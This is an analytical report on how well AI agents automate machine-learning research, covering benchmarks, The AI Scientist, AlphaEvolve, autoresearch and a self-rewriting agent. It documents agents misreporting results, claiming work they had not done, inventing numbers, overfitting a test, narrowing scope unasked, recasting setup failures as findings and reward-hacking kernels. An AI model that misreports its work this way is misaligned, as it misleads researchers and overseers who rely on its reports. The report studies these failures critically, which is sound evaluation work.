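### Lucky runs and unequal budgets

Running an agent many times helps only on tasks where it sometimes succeeds, as it does in METR's suite. On ResearchGym, the GPT-5 agent succeeded in one of three runs on one task and failed in all 12 runs on the other four tasks, where more runs might never have helped.

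Choosing the best of many attempts also inflates scores. Suppose an agent trains 20 models that all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The best-looking model will score about 73.7% on average, though it is no better than the others. Human researchers fool themselves this way too, but agents can do it faster because they can run many more variants. GPT-5.5 made 522 training attempts in Gao and colleagues' version of PostTrainBench, and only 108 improved on what it already had. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 202 attempts, of which 98 were improvements, so it was choosing its experiments much better, a difference that can't be seen from the final score alone.

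In PostTrainBench, the agent has a tiny fraction of the compute that went into the official models, but agents are much cheaper than human experts. Ten hours of an H100 cost about $30, and the model for the HumanEval run cost less than $5, which together is less than many machine-learning engineers earn in an hour. A fair comparison could fix the hours, the chips or the total cost, and the winner might depend on which is fixed. Even among agents, the leader on *FrontierCS 2* changes with the spending limit per run. Srikanth and colleagues fix a dollar budget that covers both the agent's tokens and the cost of running its programs, which seems the most useful choice for a research manager deciding how to spend money.

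### Who chooses the measure of success

Deciding what to measure is a large part of research design, and in all these tests someone has already done it. In the long-document example, the team has to create a new test of long-document reading before it can compare its small models. If that test is bad, the rest of the experiment is wasted.

In *EvalBuilder*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents 16 hours to build a cheap test of about 50 questions that would rank ten models in the same order as an expensive benchmark. The agents could see the true scores of seven models. The best attempt, by Claude Opus 4.7, put 69% of the pairs of models in the right order, where guessing would get 50%. The average across all ten attempts, by five agents on two benchmarks, was only 53%. One agent fitted its test to the seven models instead of measuring what the benchmark measures, so the test correctly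 ordered 70% of the pairs among those seven but only 14% of the pairs that included one of the other three.

Zhu and colleagues did not test people on the same task. Ranking ten fairly similar models with 50 questions is hard, and experts might not do much better. Still, agents of the same generation do far better when somebody else supplies the test.

Agents also do badly when there is no single score to improve. In *Into the Unknown* (2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues asked scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and for the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. The 15 problems are mostly in physics, chemistry and related fields. About half are exploratory, such as finding out where a method breaks down, so the agent has to decide which experiment would answer the question. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none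 met all the conditions. An automatic judge found that 114 failed on integrity, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or reported numbers that did not match the agent's own records.

The standard was strict, since one failed condition was enough to reject a paper, and a rushed human draft might also fail. The ranking deserves some suspicion because the judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and did best on integrity, passing 11 times out of 15. But the agents knew the conditions in advance and had no time limit, so it is hard to excuse so many false claims. An agent with a scoring script finds out quickly when its method doesn't work, while an agent writing a paper can simply claim that it did.

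### Which phases, and at what budget

Agents are competitive with experts at building and running experiments that take a few hours on one or a few GPUs and that a program can score. On RE-Bench, agents already outscored experts in 2024 when both had two hours, and time horizons suggest that the best models have since passed experts at eight hours. On PostTrainBench, an agent can produce a model in ten hours, for about $35, that beats the official one at a single skill, but the average result was still well short of the official models.

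Agents often do not benefit from all the time they are given. On PostTrainBench, Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, though GPT-5.1 Codex Max kept improving for all ten. When Rank and colleagues allowed 20 hours, agents often stopped before the tenth hour. GPT-5's progress on ResearchGym leveled off after about nine hours. On the short tasks in *1GC-7RC*, Codex with GPT-5.5 used only half of its time on average. These models are all from 2025 or the first half of 2026, and a scaffold might correct some of the early stopping by telling the agent to continue. Starting many agents at once is also cheap, so a lab might not need any one of them to make good use of a whole week.

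The evidence on design is mixed. Agents sometimes invent a method as good as a published one, and Opus 5.5 did so in more than half of its attempts on *FrontierCS 2*. But success varies greatly between problems and is much rarer when the agent also has to decide what to measure. The tests cover analysis mainly where it helps raise a score, so they leave out working out why a method succeeded and whether it would succeed elsewhere.

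The tests are also limited in scale. The largest model an agent trains in PostTrainBench has 4 billion parameters, and a mistake there wastes only an afternoon. In the long-document project, someone eventually has to judge whether a two-point gain in small models would hold in a model a hundred times larger. None of these tests can score that judgment, because checking it would require training the large model.

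## Systems that run whole research projects

Some systems carry out more of a research project than the tests above allow. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI, starts with a broad topic, writes a whole paper, and then reviews it. AlphaEvolve, AIDE and autoresearch search over programs by changing a piece of code, running it, and keeping the change if the score improves. The AI Scientist covers more phases of research, but the program searches have produced more that people use.

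### From an idea to a manuscript

The first version of the AI Scientist, released in 2024, needed a template from the user: a working experiment, a script to plot the results and some seed ideas. It then made changes to that experiment one after another. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that needs only a topic.

1. A language model proposes research ideas, each with a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It searches a database of papers and drops ideas that are too close to existing work.
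2. The system writes an experiment from scratch and develops it in four stages: a working prototype, tuning, the main experiments, and ablations (removing one component at a time to see whether it matters). In each stage it grows a tree of programs and runs several at once. If a program crashes or draws an unclear chart, the system labels it buggy and may try to repair it later.
3. At the end of each stage, a language model picks the best program, and the next stage starts from it. The system also repeats the chosen experiments with different random seeds to measure how much the results vary.
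4. A language model writes the paper and adds citations, and another model that can read images criticizes the figures.
5. An automated reviewer writes five reviews and then makes a decision based on all of them.

A language model has to choose between programs in step 3 because an open-ended project has no single score. The system's quality therefore depends on how well language models judge research.

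*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in March 2026, describes both versions and compares the automated reviewer's decisions with real ones from ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and rejected papers) was 66%. Human reviewers got the same figure in an experiment at NeurIPS, another major conference.

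However, the automated reviewer is more lenient than the human reviewers. It accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected and rejected 17% of those the conference had accepted. For the human reviewers, these figures were 17% and 52%. This leniency makes it a poor filter for a system that can produce papers cheaply. If one in twenty generated papers deserved acceptance, only about 8% of the papers it accepted would be good.

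Yamada and colleagues also used the reviewer to show that the system's papers get better with newer models and more compute. The trend is probably real, but better prose could account for some of it. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, cites audits in which automated reviewers overrated papers written by language models and marked down statements that pointed out risks.

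### One paper out of three

In 2025, the team submitted three of version 2's papers to an ICLR workshop on ideas that hadn't worked, with the organizers' permission. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold and in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The other two scored below the threshold. The team then withdrew the successful paper, as it had agreed in advance.

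The paper tested whether penalizing large changes between a network's successive internal states helps it combine familiar parts in new ways. The penalty didn't help and sometimes made results worse. Reviewers liked the clear negative result but wanted a better explanation of why the idea should have worked. When the team read the paper, it also found that the text did not make clear which part of the network the penalty applied to, that the datasets may have overlapped, and that some figure captions were inaccurate.

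People chose the most promising outputs at every stage, though they didn't edit the text or the code. They selected the three papers because each fit the workshop's topic, had code that correctly implemented the idea, and was properly formatted. Yamada and colleagues argue that without this filtering the system would have produced the same three papers along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but somebody would still have had to find those three among the others. Checking whether code correctly implements an idea is a substantial part of a researcher's job.

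The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. One acceptance out of three is below the workshop's rate, but three papers are too few to show that they were weaker than usual. If three ordinary submissions each had an independent 70% chance, the probability that at most one would be accepted would be about 22%. The team judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference.

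Peer review is also a noisy test. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) that NeurIPS has twice given the same papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. Sakana disclosed its two failures, which makes its experiment more informative than a report of its success alone. Intology's system Zochi got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research, but people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to the reviewers.

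### Wrong numbers and invented results

An auditor can check the code and logs, which reviewers normally don't see. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked version 1 to make recommendation algorithms use less energy. Five of its 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. One of the others reported better accuracy but used more computation, when the goal was to use less. The system labeled micro-batching, a well-established technique, as novel. Several manuscripts contained invented results, and the placeholder "Conclusions Here" was left in the text. Beel and colleagues compared the quality to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate rushing to meet a deadline. But each paper cost only $6 to $15 and took about three and a half hours of a person's time.

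Version 2 still has some of these problems. *YouRA* (2026) compares it with two other systems, one of them built by the people doing the comparison. Two automatic analyzers agreed that 17 of version 2's 30 papers used real data. Simulated data can be legitimate, and the workshop paper used it too. More worryingly, an automatic detector flagged faked experimental results in papers from the three systems, and when people checked 85 of these warnings, they confirmed 64.

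When a number in an agent's paper is unsupported, the agent has often misreported real work rather than made the number up. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) returned to the 135 follow-up papers that Lee and colleagues had collected, 114 of which failed on integrity. They tried to trace 256 numbers from 18 of the papers to the agents' own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in those files, but they came from a different experiment, measure or run. Overt cheating, such as writing results directly into the code, was very rare.

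Misattributed numbers can do as much damage as invented ones. In the long-document project, an agent might attach one small model's score to another, and the team might then choose the wrong share of long documents for the full-scale run. These errors are also harder to catch automatically, because a program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would accept 87% to 95% of them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that looks for the right source. People agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers it examined.

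The researchers also regraded 30 of the papers with a different judge model and scaffold, and twice as many passed, which casts doubt on the exact count of 114 failures. The companies' groups of agents still ranked in the same order, so the comparison between companies is more reliable than the absolute pass rate.

Agents could catch these mistakes before they finish, but Lee and colleagues found that the agents checked their own work too leniently, seldom abandoned a failing approach, and reduced the project's scope without being asked. Many also stopped before the paper was complete, so the testers relaunched them up to five times. Kirgis and colleagues had agents get automated reviews of their drafts during a project. The agents responded to serious criticism by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but kept the flawed experiments.

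### Searching over programs

A program search avoids most of these reporting errors, because a script measures each result and records which program produced it. *AIDE* (2025) gives a simple version of the method. Let *T* be the tree of all programs tried so far, and *s* the program that the agent will build on. Step *n* consists of three operations:

$$s_n = f(s, \Sigma(T_{n-1})), \qquad v_n = h(s_n), \qquad s \leftarrow \pi(T_n)$$

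Here *f* is a language model that writes a new program from *s* and a summary Σ of the tree. The function *h* runs the program and returns its score, and the search policy π chooses which program to build on next. After a fixed number of steps, AIDE returns the program with the best score. Because it keeps the whole tree, it can go back to an earlier program when a series of changes stops improving the score. The second version of The AI Scientist uses a search based on this design to run its experiments.

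Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is even simpler. The agent edits one training script, trains a small language model for about five minutes, and measures its loss (prediction error) on text held back from training. The agent keeps the edit if the loss falls and undoes it otherwise. VentureBeat reports that in one overnight run, the agent ran 126 experiments and lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. In a two-day run, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes made a larger, though still fairly small, model train 11% faster.

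Much of this could be ordinary tuning, which researchers have automated for years without language models. In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, such as model depth and learning rates, and let established search algorithms adjust them. Each method got 24 hours of training time and three runs. The starting loss was about 0.991 (lower is better).

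| Method | Best loss, with standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Agent editing the code, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
| Agent editing the code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |
| TPE, a classical algorithm | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| Classical algorithm combined with Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 |

With Opus 4.6, the agent essentially tied with TPE, a search algorithm with no built-in knowledge of language models. Nobody had to choose ranges for the settings the agent searched, so it could in principle have found an improvement outside the usual ranges, but this freedom didn't produce a better result in this experiment. The winning hybrid uses a classical algorithm to keep track of the search and takes a language model's suggestion on 30% of the trials. This makes sense because language models can draw on a lot of information about training but are bad at keeping track of hundreds of earlier results.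 The smaller models, for example, kept proposing settings that made training run out of memory.

AlphaEvolve has the strongest practical results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which a fast Gemini model proposes many changes to a program and a stronger one proposes fewer, better changes. Automatic evaluators score the resulting programs and store them in a database, and an evolutionary algorithm chooses which ones to use in later prompts. AlphaEvolve found a scheduling rule that recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, and a 23% speedup for an important kernel used to train Gemini.

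The faster kernel reduced Gemini's training time by 1%. The formula for partial speedups in the first section implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. A 1% saving is still worth a lot because training is so expensive, and AlphaEvolve cut the work of optimizing kernels from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing cache memory, which had previously taken people months, and that Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest models. Google has sold AlphaEvolve to its cloud customers since July 2026, according to an update to the announcement by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

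These are Google's own figures, and Google doesn't say how many projects failed. But the company runs the scheduling rule in its data centers, which is a tougher test than workshop peer review. The method works only if someone supplies the evaluator. In its 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve as suitable for any problem whose solution is an algorithm that a computer can verify, which excludes most of the decide phase.

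### An agent that rewrites another agent

A scaffold is a program too, so a research agent can search for a better one. In September 2026, Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI published results from AIDE², a system that does this by repeating four steps.

1. An outer agent reads the code of the best research agent so far and the grades of earlier versions, and writes a modified version.
2. The modified agent works on a set of tasks in machine-learning engineering, algorithm design and scaffold design. It sees a public score for each solution and stops when it has spent a fixed amount of money.
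3. Scripts score its chosen solutions on private data. The average over all the tasks is the agent's grade.
4. If the grade is higher than the best so far, the outer agent edits this new version in the next round.

The outer agent ran on Claude Opus 4.7, and the agent it was rewriting ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Neither model changed, so any improvement came from the scaffold. In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, seven of which set a new best grade, raising it from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749. The whole process was run two more times, with two improvements in one run and four in the other.

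The final grade is probably too high, because the best of many noisy grades tends to include some luck. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the agents on four benchmarks that had not been used to choose the rewrites. The table gives the average results and standard errors, and higher is better throughout.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Weco's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
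| ALE-Bench (optimization contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-bench (percentile, as a fraction) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| WeatherBench 2 (gain in forecast skill) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.7 ± 1.2 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |

The final agent, from step 85, beat the starting agent by 2.6 to 7.4 standard errors of the difference, so the rewriting produced a better agent. It beat Weco's agent by 7.7 standard errors on ALE-Bench and about 2 on WeatherBench 2, but by only 1.1 on MLE-bench and 0.2 on FML-Bench, which are effectively ties. The ALE-Bench lead is less impressive than it looks because Weco's agent scored no higher there than the stripped-down starting agent, so the two years of human work on Weco's agent had evidently not gone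 into problems of that kind.

The weather result is the most interesting, because none of the tasks used to choose rewrites involved weather or physics. Both rewritten agents found nearly the same improvement to the forecasting program in all three runs. The starting agent and Weco's agent each found a comparable improvement in at most one run. Three runs are very few, but the rewritten agents seem to have become more reliable on an unfamiliar problem.

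Most of the changes concern how the agent spends its budget. The starting agent always worked on its highest-scoring program and put the full history of the search into its prompts. The final agent switches between five strategies, such as conservative edits and aggressive rewrites, and periodically tries a new strategy on its best program. It also replaces the history with a short summary, which makes prompts about 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run and leaves more money for further steps. Human engineers use similar techniques. A new rule meant to avoid picking programs that scored well by luck never changed the agent's choice in the held-out runs. One rewrite repaired a faulty scoring script in a selection task, which may have raised the grade without making the agent better at research.

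Some of the benefit carries over to other models. On ALE-Bench, with a budget of $20 per run, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the final scaffold, slightly more than the 1796 that Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model, scored with the starting scaffold. On MLE-bench, however, the final scaffold did not measurably change Fable 5's score. Strong models may benefit less from a better scaffold on some tasks.

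These results do not show that the gains compound. Weco's agent did all the rewriting in the eight-day run, so the improved agents were never used to improve agents. For gains to compound, an agent that is better at research would also have to be better at improving agents. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues had the agent from step 47 do the rewriting and compared it with Weco's agent, with three runs of 50 steps each. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782. The step-47 agent got close to its final grade in about 20 steps instead of 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the test inconclusive and say that enough runs to settle the question would be prohibitively expensive.

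### Proofs and training runs

Long autonomous research has gone furthest in mathematics. In September 2026, about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Credit for the result is disputed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. In October, an internal Claude model found the core of an unexpectedly fast algorithm for 3-SAT, a basic problem in logic, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Mathematics suits this kind of work because a computer can check a fully formal proof step by step. Agents can make thousands of failed attempts without much harm, since a successful proof can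 be verified without trusting the agent that wrote it.

Some machine learning work seems checkable in a similar way. A faster kernel should give the right output, and its speed can be timed. But even kernels are harder to check than proofs. When Srikanth and colleagues measured reward hacking, they found many kernels that were fast in an isolated test but lost most of the speedup, or crashed, inside a real training program.

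Training methods are even less like mathematics, because an improvement found on a small model can disappear on a large one, whereas a proof doesn't need to be checked again for larger numbers. The measurements are also noisy, and a lower loss doesn't guarantee a more useful model. Autoresearch could try 700 changes in two days because its model was tiny. Nobody could afford to try that many at the scale of a leading model, so the approach works only to the extent that small experiments predict the results of large ones. Karpathy's changes did carry over to a somewhat larger model, but that increase was small compared with the hundredfold one in the long-document example.

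### What human direction adds

Navier–Stokes was also a famous problem with an exact statement, so OpenAI's agents didn't have to decide what was worth solving. Machine learning research usually requires that decision. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, measured how much people can help with it. They asked an agent running Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 to build a valid benchmark for research agents that strong models would find hard, and to improve it over ten rounds. In each round, other models attempted the benchmark's ten tasks, and a judge model checked whether the tasks were correct, feasible and useful.

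When the agent worked without human direction and chose its own subject, it produced a benchmark on which Claude Opus 5 scored 98.0 out of 100, which makes the benchmark nearly useless for measuring progress. In other runs, a person gave the agent either one sentence about what to measure or detailed instructions with a list of sources. One of these benchmarks tests whether a model can judge if an author's reply resolves a reviewer's criticism of a paper. Opus 5 scored 83.1 on the version built from one sentence and 65.9 on the one built from detailed instructions. On a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that have already failed, it scored 90.7 and 84.4, respectively.

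The exact numbers deserve some caution, because the second difference is small for a test of ten tasks and the same model built the benchmarks and judged their quality. The detailed instructions also came with sources that a person had selected, which may have helped as much as the instructions. Still, the result fits the poor performance of the agents that had to build cheap tests in *EvalBuilder*. The judge criticized some tasks for giving away their answers in the accompanying files, and others for using textbook bugs that the models had probably memorized.

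Li and colleagues also tested whether advice helps once the work is under way. The agent worked alone for five rounds on a benchmark about bugs that quietly make training worse, and the researchers then split the project into two copies. The agent continued alone on one copy and received a person's advice on how to build the tasks for the other. The copy with advice produced the harder benchmark.

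## Research judgment graded by experts

A script can score a decision only if the person who wrote the script already knew the right answer or could name a metric that a good decision would improve. Many research decisions meet neither condition. When the long-document experiment gives mixed results, someone has to decide whether to repeat the runs, change the mix of documents or drop the idea, and two good researchers might choose differently for sound reasons. A tester therefore has to ask someone who knows the field whether an agent's choice was sensible.

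Automatic scores can also be too generous. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test in which an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 changes to two large open-source projects. METR scored the agent's code with the tests that human programmers had written for their own versions of the same changes. The agent's code often worked but was hard to use as written, and METR found problems with test coverage, formatting and general quality. The sample is small and the model is old, but the same thing can happen in research, where an experiment can run without errors and still answer the wrong question.

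### How expert grading works

In a blind comparison, graders see an agent's work next to a person's without knowing which is which. This keeps their opinions of AI from affecting the scores, but it can't correct a mistake that all the graders share, such as the Stanford reviewers' initial preference for a language model's research ideas.

A rubric makes a grade easier to explain and repeat, and it shows where the work fell short. But it adds up criteria as if they were independent, so a report could earn 90% for clear writing, correct code and neat charts and still be worthless because it lacked a valid comparison.

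Testers usually have two people grade some of the same work and check how often they agree. The raw percentage can be deceptive. If two graders each reject 90% of what they see, they will agree on 82% of it even if they decide at random. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. If *p*(o) is the observed rate of agreement and *p*(e) is the rate expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

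In this example, graders who agreed 91% of the time would have a kappa of only 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Most agents' research still fails, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that the graders share a standard.

A single grader's standard can also shift. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety contest run by Apart Research. Schipper read seven in one evening and the eighth the next day, and a script that tracked the scores showed that Schipper's standard had dropped by three quarters of a level along the way. If a standard can drop that much within two days, grades given a year apart may not be comparable.

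The main obstacle is the time grading takes. The contest's organizers expected judges to spend 20 to 30 minutes on each report. At that rate, reading all 234 entries once takes 78 to 117 hours, and measuring agreement between judges requires a second judge to read at least some of them. To save time, *Benchmarking real work*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, suggests that engineers save a copy of their code and a rough specification before starting a piece of real work. After they finish, an AI system would turn the record into a task with grading criteria. Because the engineer has just solved the problem, checking the criteria or grading an agent's attempt takes them much less effort than it would take a stranger.

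### METR's judgment tasks

METR has been adding open-ended tasks to its tests. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists eight, from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were significantly weaker on challenges that required strategic judgment, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

In a review of Claude Mythos 5 published the same month, METR (2026) reported that the model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information on an open-ended research task. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that last several weeks. In its September review of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used an open-ended research task called Sunlight and a test of conceptual argument.

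The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included two kinds of judgment task. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The task is a good choice because METR's staff design evaluations themselves and know what they would use, but their grades therefore reflect the needs of one organization. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, METR's staff did not consider any of the designs useful.

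The same summary quotes METR as rating newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, while models of a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These ratings are compatible with finding no useful designs if METR calls a design useful only when it passes comfortably, or if the bar is a lower standard than usefulness. Either way, a count of useful designs would be zero in both years and would not show the improvement. The improvement is less certain than a rise in a test score, since it depends on the graders' standard staying the same.

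In the other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This matters for machine learning research because researchers often have to judge arguments that no experiment has yet tested, including their own reasons for expecting an idea to work. The result also casts doubt on replacing expert graders with models, which would be the cheapest way to expand this kind of testing.

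### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tests agents on the jobs its own staff do, such as designing graphics, planning research projects and drafting short articles. In a first round in October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, with 100% meaning Epoch AI would be willing to hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two top models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%. They add that Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back any of this work if a person had submitted it.

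In Hong's November round, where no model met the employee standard on any task, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 about 82%. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Either the index misses something that matters in real work, or Epoch AI's tasks happen to suit Claude. It is hard to tell which with so few tasks.

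A model that scores 65% may be less than 65% of the way to doing the job because, as Hong and colleagues point out, it may be meeting the easier criteria. In October, for example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into feasible experiments.

In the November research tasks, models repeatedly reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That makes the other faults harder to fix, because an agent that can't recognize a better version has no reason to revise its own.

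In the clearest example, from the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first. Because the agent had built and run the experiment, it might have scored well on working code despite misinterpreting the results.

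Two Claude models did better in November at analyzing a data center, reaching the level Epoch AI would expect from a contractor. This fits the pattern from October, when models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. Contractor-level work is still useful, since a company can pay for it and have an employee check it.

Epoch AI's choice of tasks partly explains why no task reached the employee standard. It dropped a basic chart-making task from the October round because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If Epoch AI removes each task once a model can do it, only tasks that models fail will remain. The number of tasks removed would then be as informative as the scores on the remaining ones.

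### Taking over a project halfway

Most tests give the agent a clean folder and complete instructions. In practice, a researcher usually asks an agent to do one step of a project that already contains old drafts and failed attempts. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) has 75 tasks built from recorded sessions in which researchers used agents on their own projects. The tasks cover seven stages of research, from surveying the literature to writing.

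Each task starts from a real request in a recorded session. The agent gets that request, a summary of earlier requests that still apply (about ten on average), and all the files as they were at that moment. A judge model then uses a hidden checklist, averaging 16 yes-or-no items per task, to test whether the agent did what the researcher wanted, and people reviewed the tasks. Lin and colleagues wrote the checklist partly from what happened later in the session, because people often reveal what they wanted only when they complain about what they got. They kept a requirement found this way only if a competent researcher could have inferred it at the time of the request.

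Grading against a checklist takes less expert time than having an expert grade every answer, because the expert's judgment is needed only once, for the checklist. Lin and colleagues tested the judge with an empty answer, which should score almost nothing, and an invented answer that looked complete, which should score well below real attempts.

GPT-6.1 Sol met every item on 66.2% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 on 56.9%. The other five models did so on about 40% or less, with Qwen3.8-27B lowest at 25.8%. The share of individual items met varied much less, with only 13 percentage points between the best and worst models. Small differences per item add up when every item has to be right, as small errors do over the steps of a long computer task.

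Many of the failures occurred because the models missed requirements that came from earlier decisions and existing files. When Lin and colleagues counted only the items about what to deliver and general good practice, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi K3 each passed about 69% of the tasks. Adding those requirements lowered their scores to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. On a test without a project history, the three models would have scored much higher and about the same as each other.

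In one task, the agent had to repair a broken training program. Two attempts got training running again, but one met all 20 items and the other met 16. The lower-scoring attempt had changed how the program handled coordinates, labels and losses, so it no longer followed the method in the paper that the project was based on. A script that checked only whether training resumed would have passed both, and a researcher using the lower-scoring version would have collected results for a different method.

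Design and execution were among the three hardest stages for every model. The scores are hard to compare with a person's, because a colleague who took over a project from a summary and about 40 untidy files would also miss some requirements. Many items also test attention to instructions more than the ability to choose a good question. *ARE-bench* is strong evidence about whether a researcher can hand an agent one step of a project, but weaker evidence about whether an agent could lead one.

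### The conduct expected of an intern

In *Act As a Real Researcher*, Wang, Lv and colleagues (2026) looked for tasks that people find easy and agents get wrong. Their test, AARRI-Bench, has 82 tasks. Researchers ranging from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students wrote them, drawing on their own frustrations with agents. A script scores each task as passed or failed, which is possible because the authors chose situations where they already knew what a sensible researcher would do.

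Wang and colleagues tested 16 combinations of model and scaffold, whose scores ranged from 51.3% to 68.3%. The best was Claude Opus 4.7 in a very simple scaffold called Mini-SWE-Agent. The table converts its percentages into numbers of tasks.

| Category | Examples of what it tests | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Finding a paper's real contribution; telling an advance from work written to please reviewers | 22 of 34 |
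| Mindset | Disagreeing with a bad instruction; recognizing a dead end | 10 of 13 |
| Interaction | Using existing tools; communicating with colleagues | 16 of 21 |
| Hands-on | Coding, setting up experiments, processing data | 8 of 14 |

Agents had the lowest pass rate on the hands-on tasks and the highest on the mindset tasks, the opposite of what we would expect if they were good at execution and bad at judgment. The categories are too small to rank firmly, and the authors picked tasks in every category because agents tend to fail them. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that agents' weaknesses divide neatly into judgment and everything else.

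Wang and colleagues also conclude that simple scaffolds can beat elaborate ones, because Opus 4.7 passed 68.3% of the tasks in a simple scaffold but only 62.2% in Claude Code. That is a difference of five tasks out of 82, which could easily be chance. Opus 4.7 is several releases old, so current models would probably score higher than 68.3%.

### A lasting gap or hidden progress

In all these tests, agents did worse at open-ended research work than their coding scores suggest. OpenAI has similarly found that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America. People disagree about whether the gap will last.

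The argument for a lasting gap is based on how models learn. Reinforcement learning has worked best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another LessWrong essay, describes a common version of the argument, in which feedback on research taste takes a very long time to arrive and even peer review often fails to show how much an idea will matter. On this view, judge models, human preferences and simulated research can't replace the missing feedback, because only time and real use show which ideas were good. Epoch AI's finding that models prefer their own output to better human work supports part of this, since a judge model with that bias would give poor feedback in training.

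The argument is strongest for choosing a research direction and much weaker for most of the mistakes that graders found. GPT-6 Astra could have found its token-budget error in a few minutes by reading some of the empty answers. The agent that changed the method in *ARE-bench* could have compared its code with the paper. Feedback on this kind of judgment doesn't have to be slow, because developers can create thousands of experiments with known flaws and reward a model for finding them. Models will probably get better at it.

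A strict standard can conceal steady improvement. Suppose a piece of research has to meet ten independent requirements, and experts reject it if it misses any. The table shows how often a model would succeed as it improved.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance that experts accept the work |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 65% | 1.3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |

For most of this improvement, a tester with a dozen tasks would probably report that the model had never produced acceptable work. The acceptance rate would then rise quickly, although the model had been improving at a constant rate.

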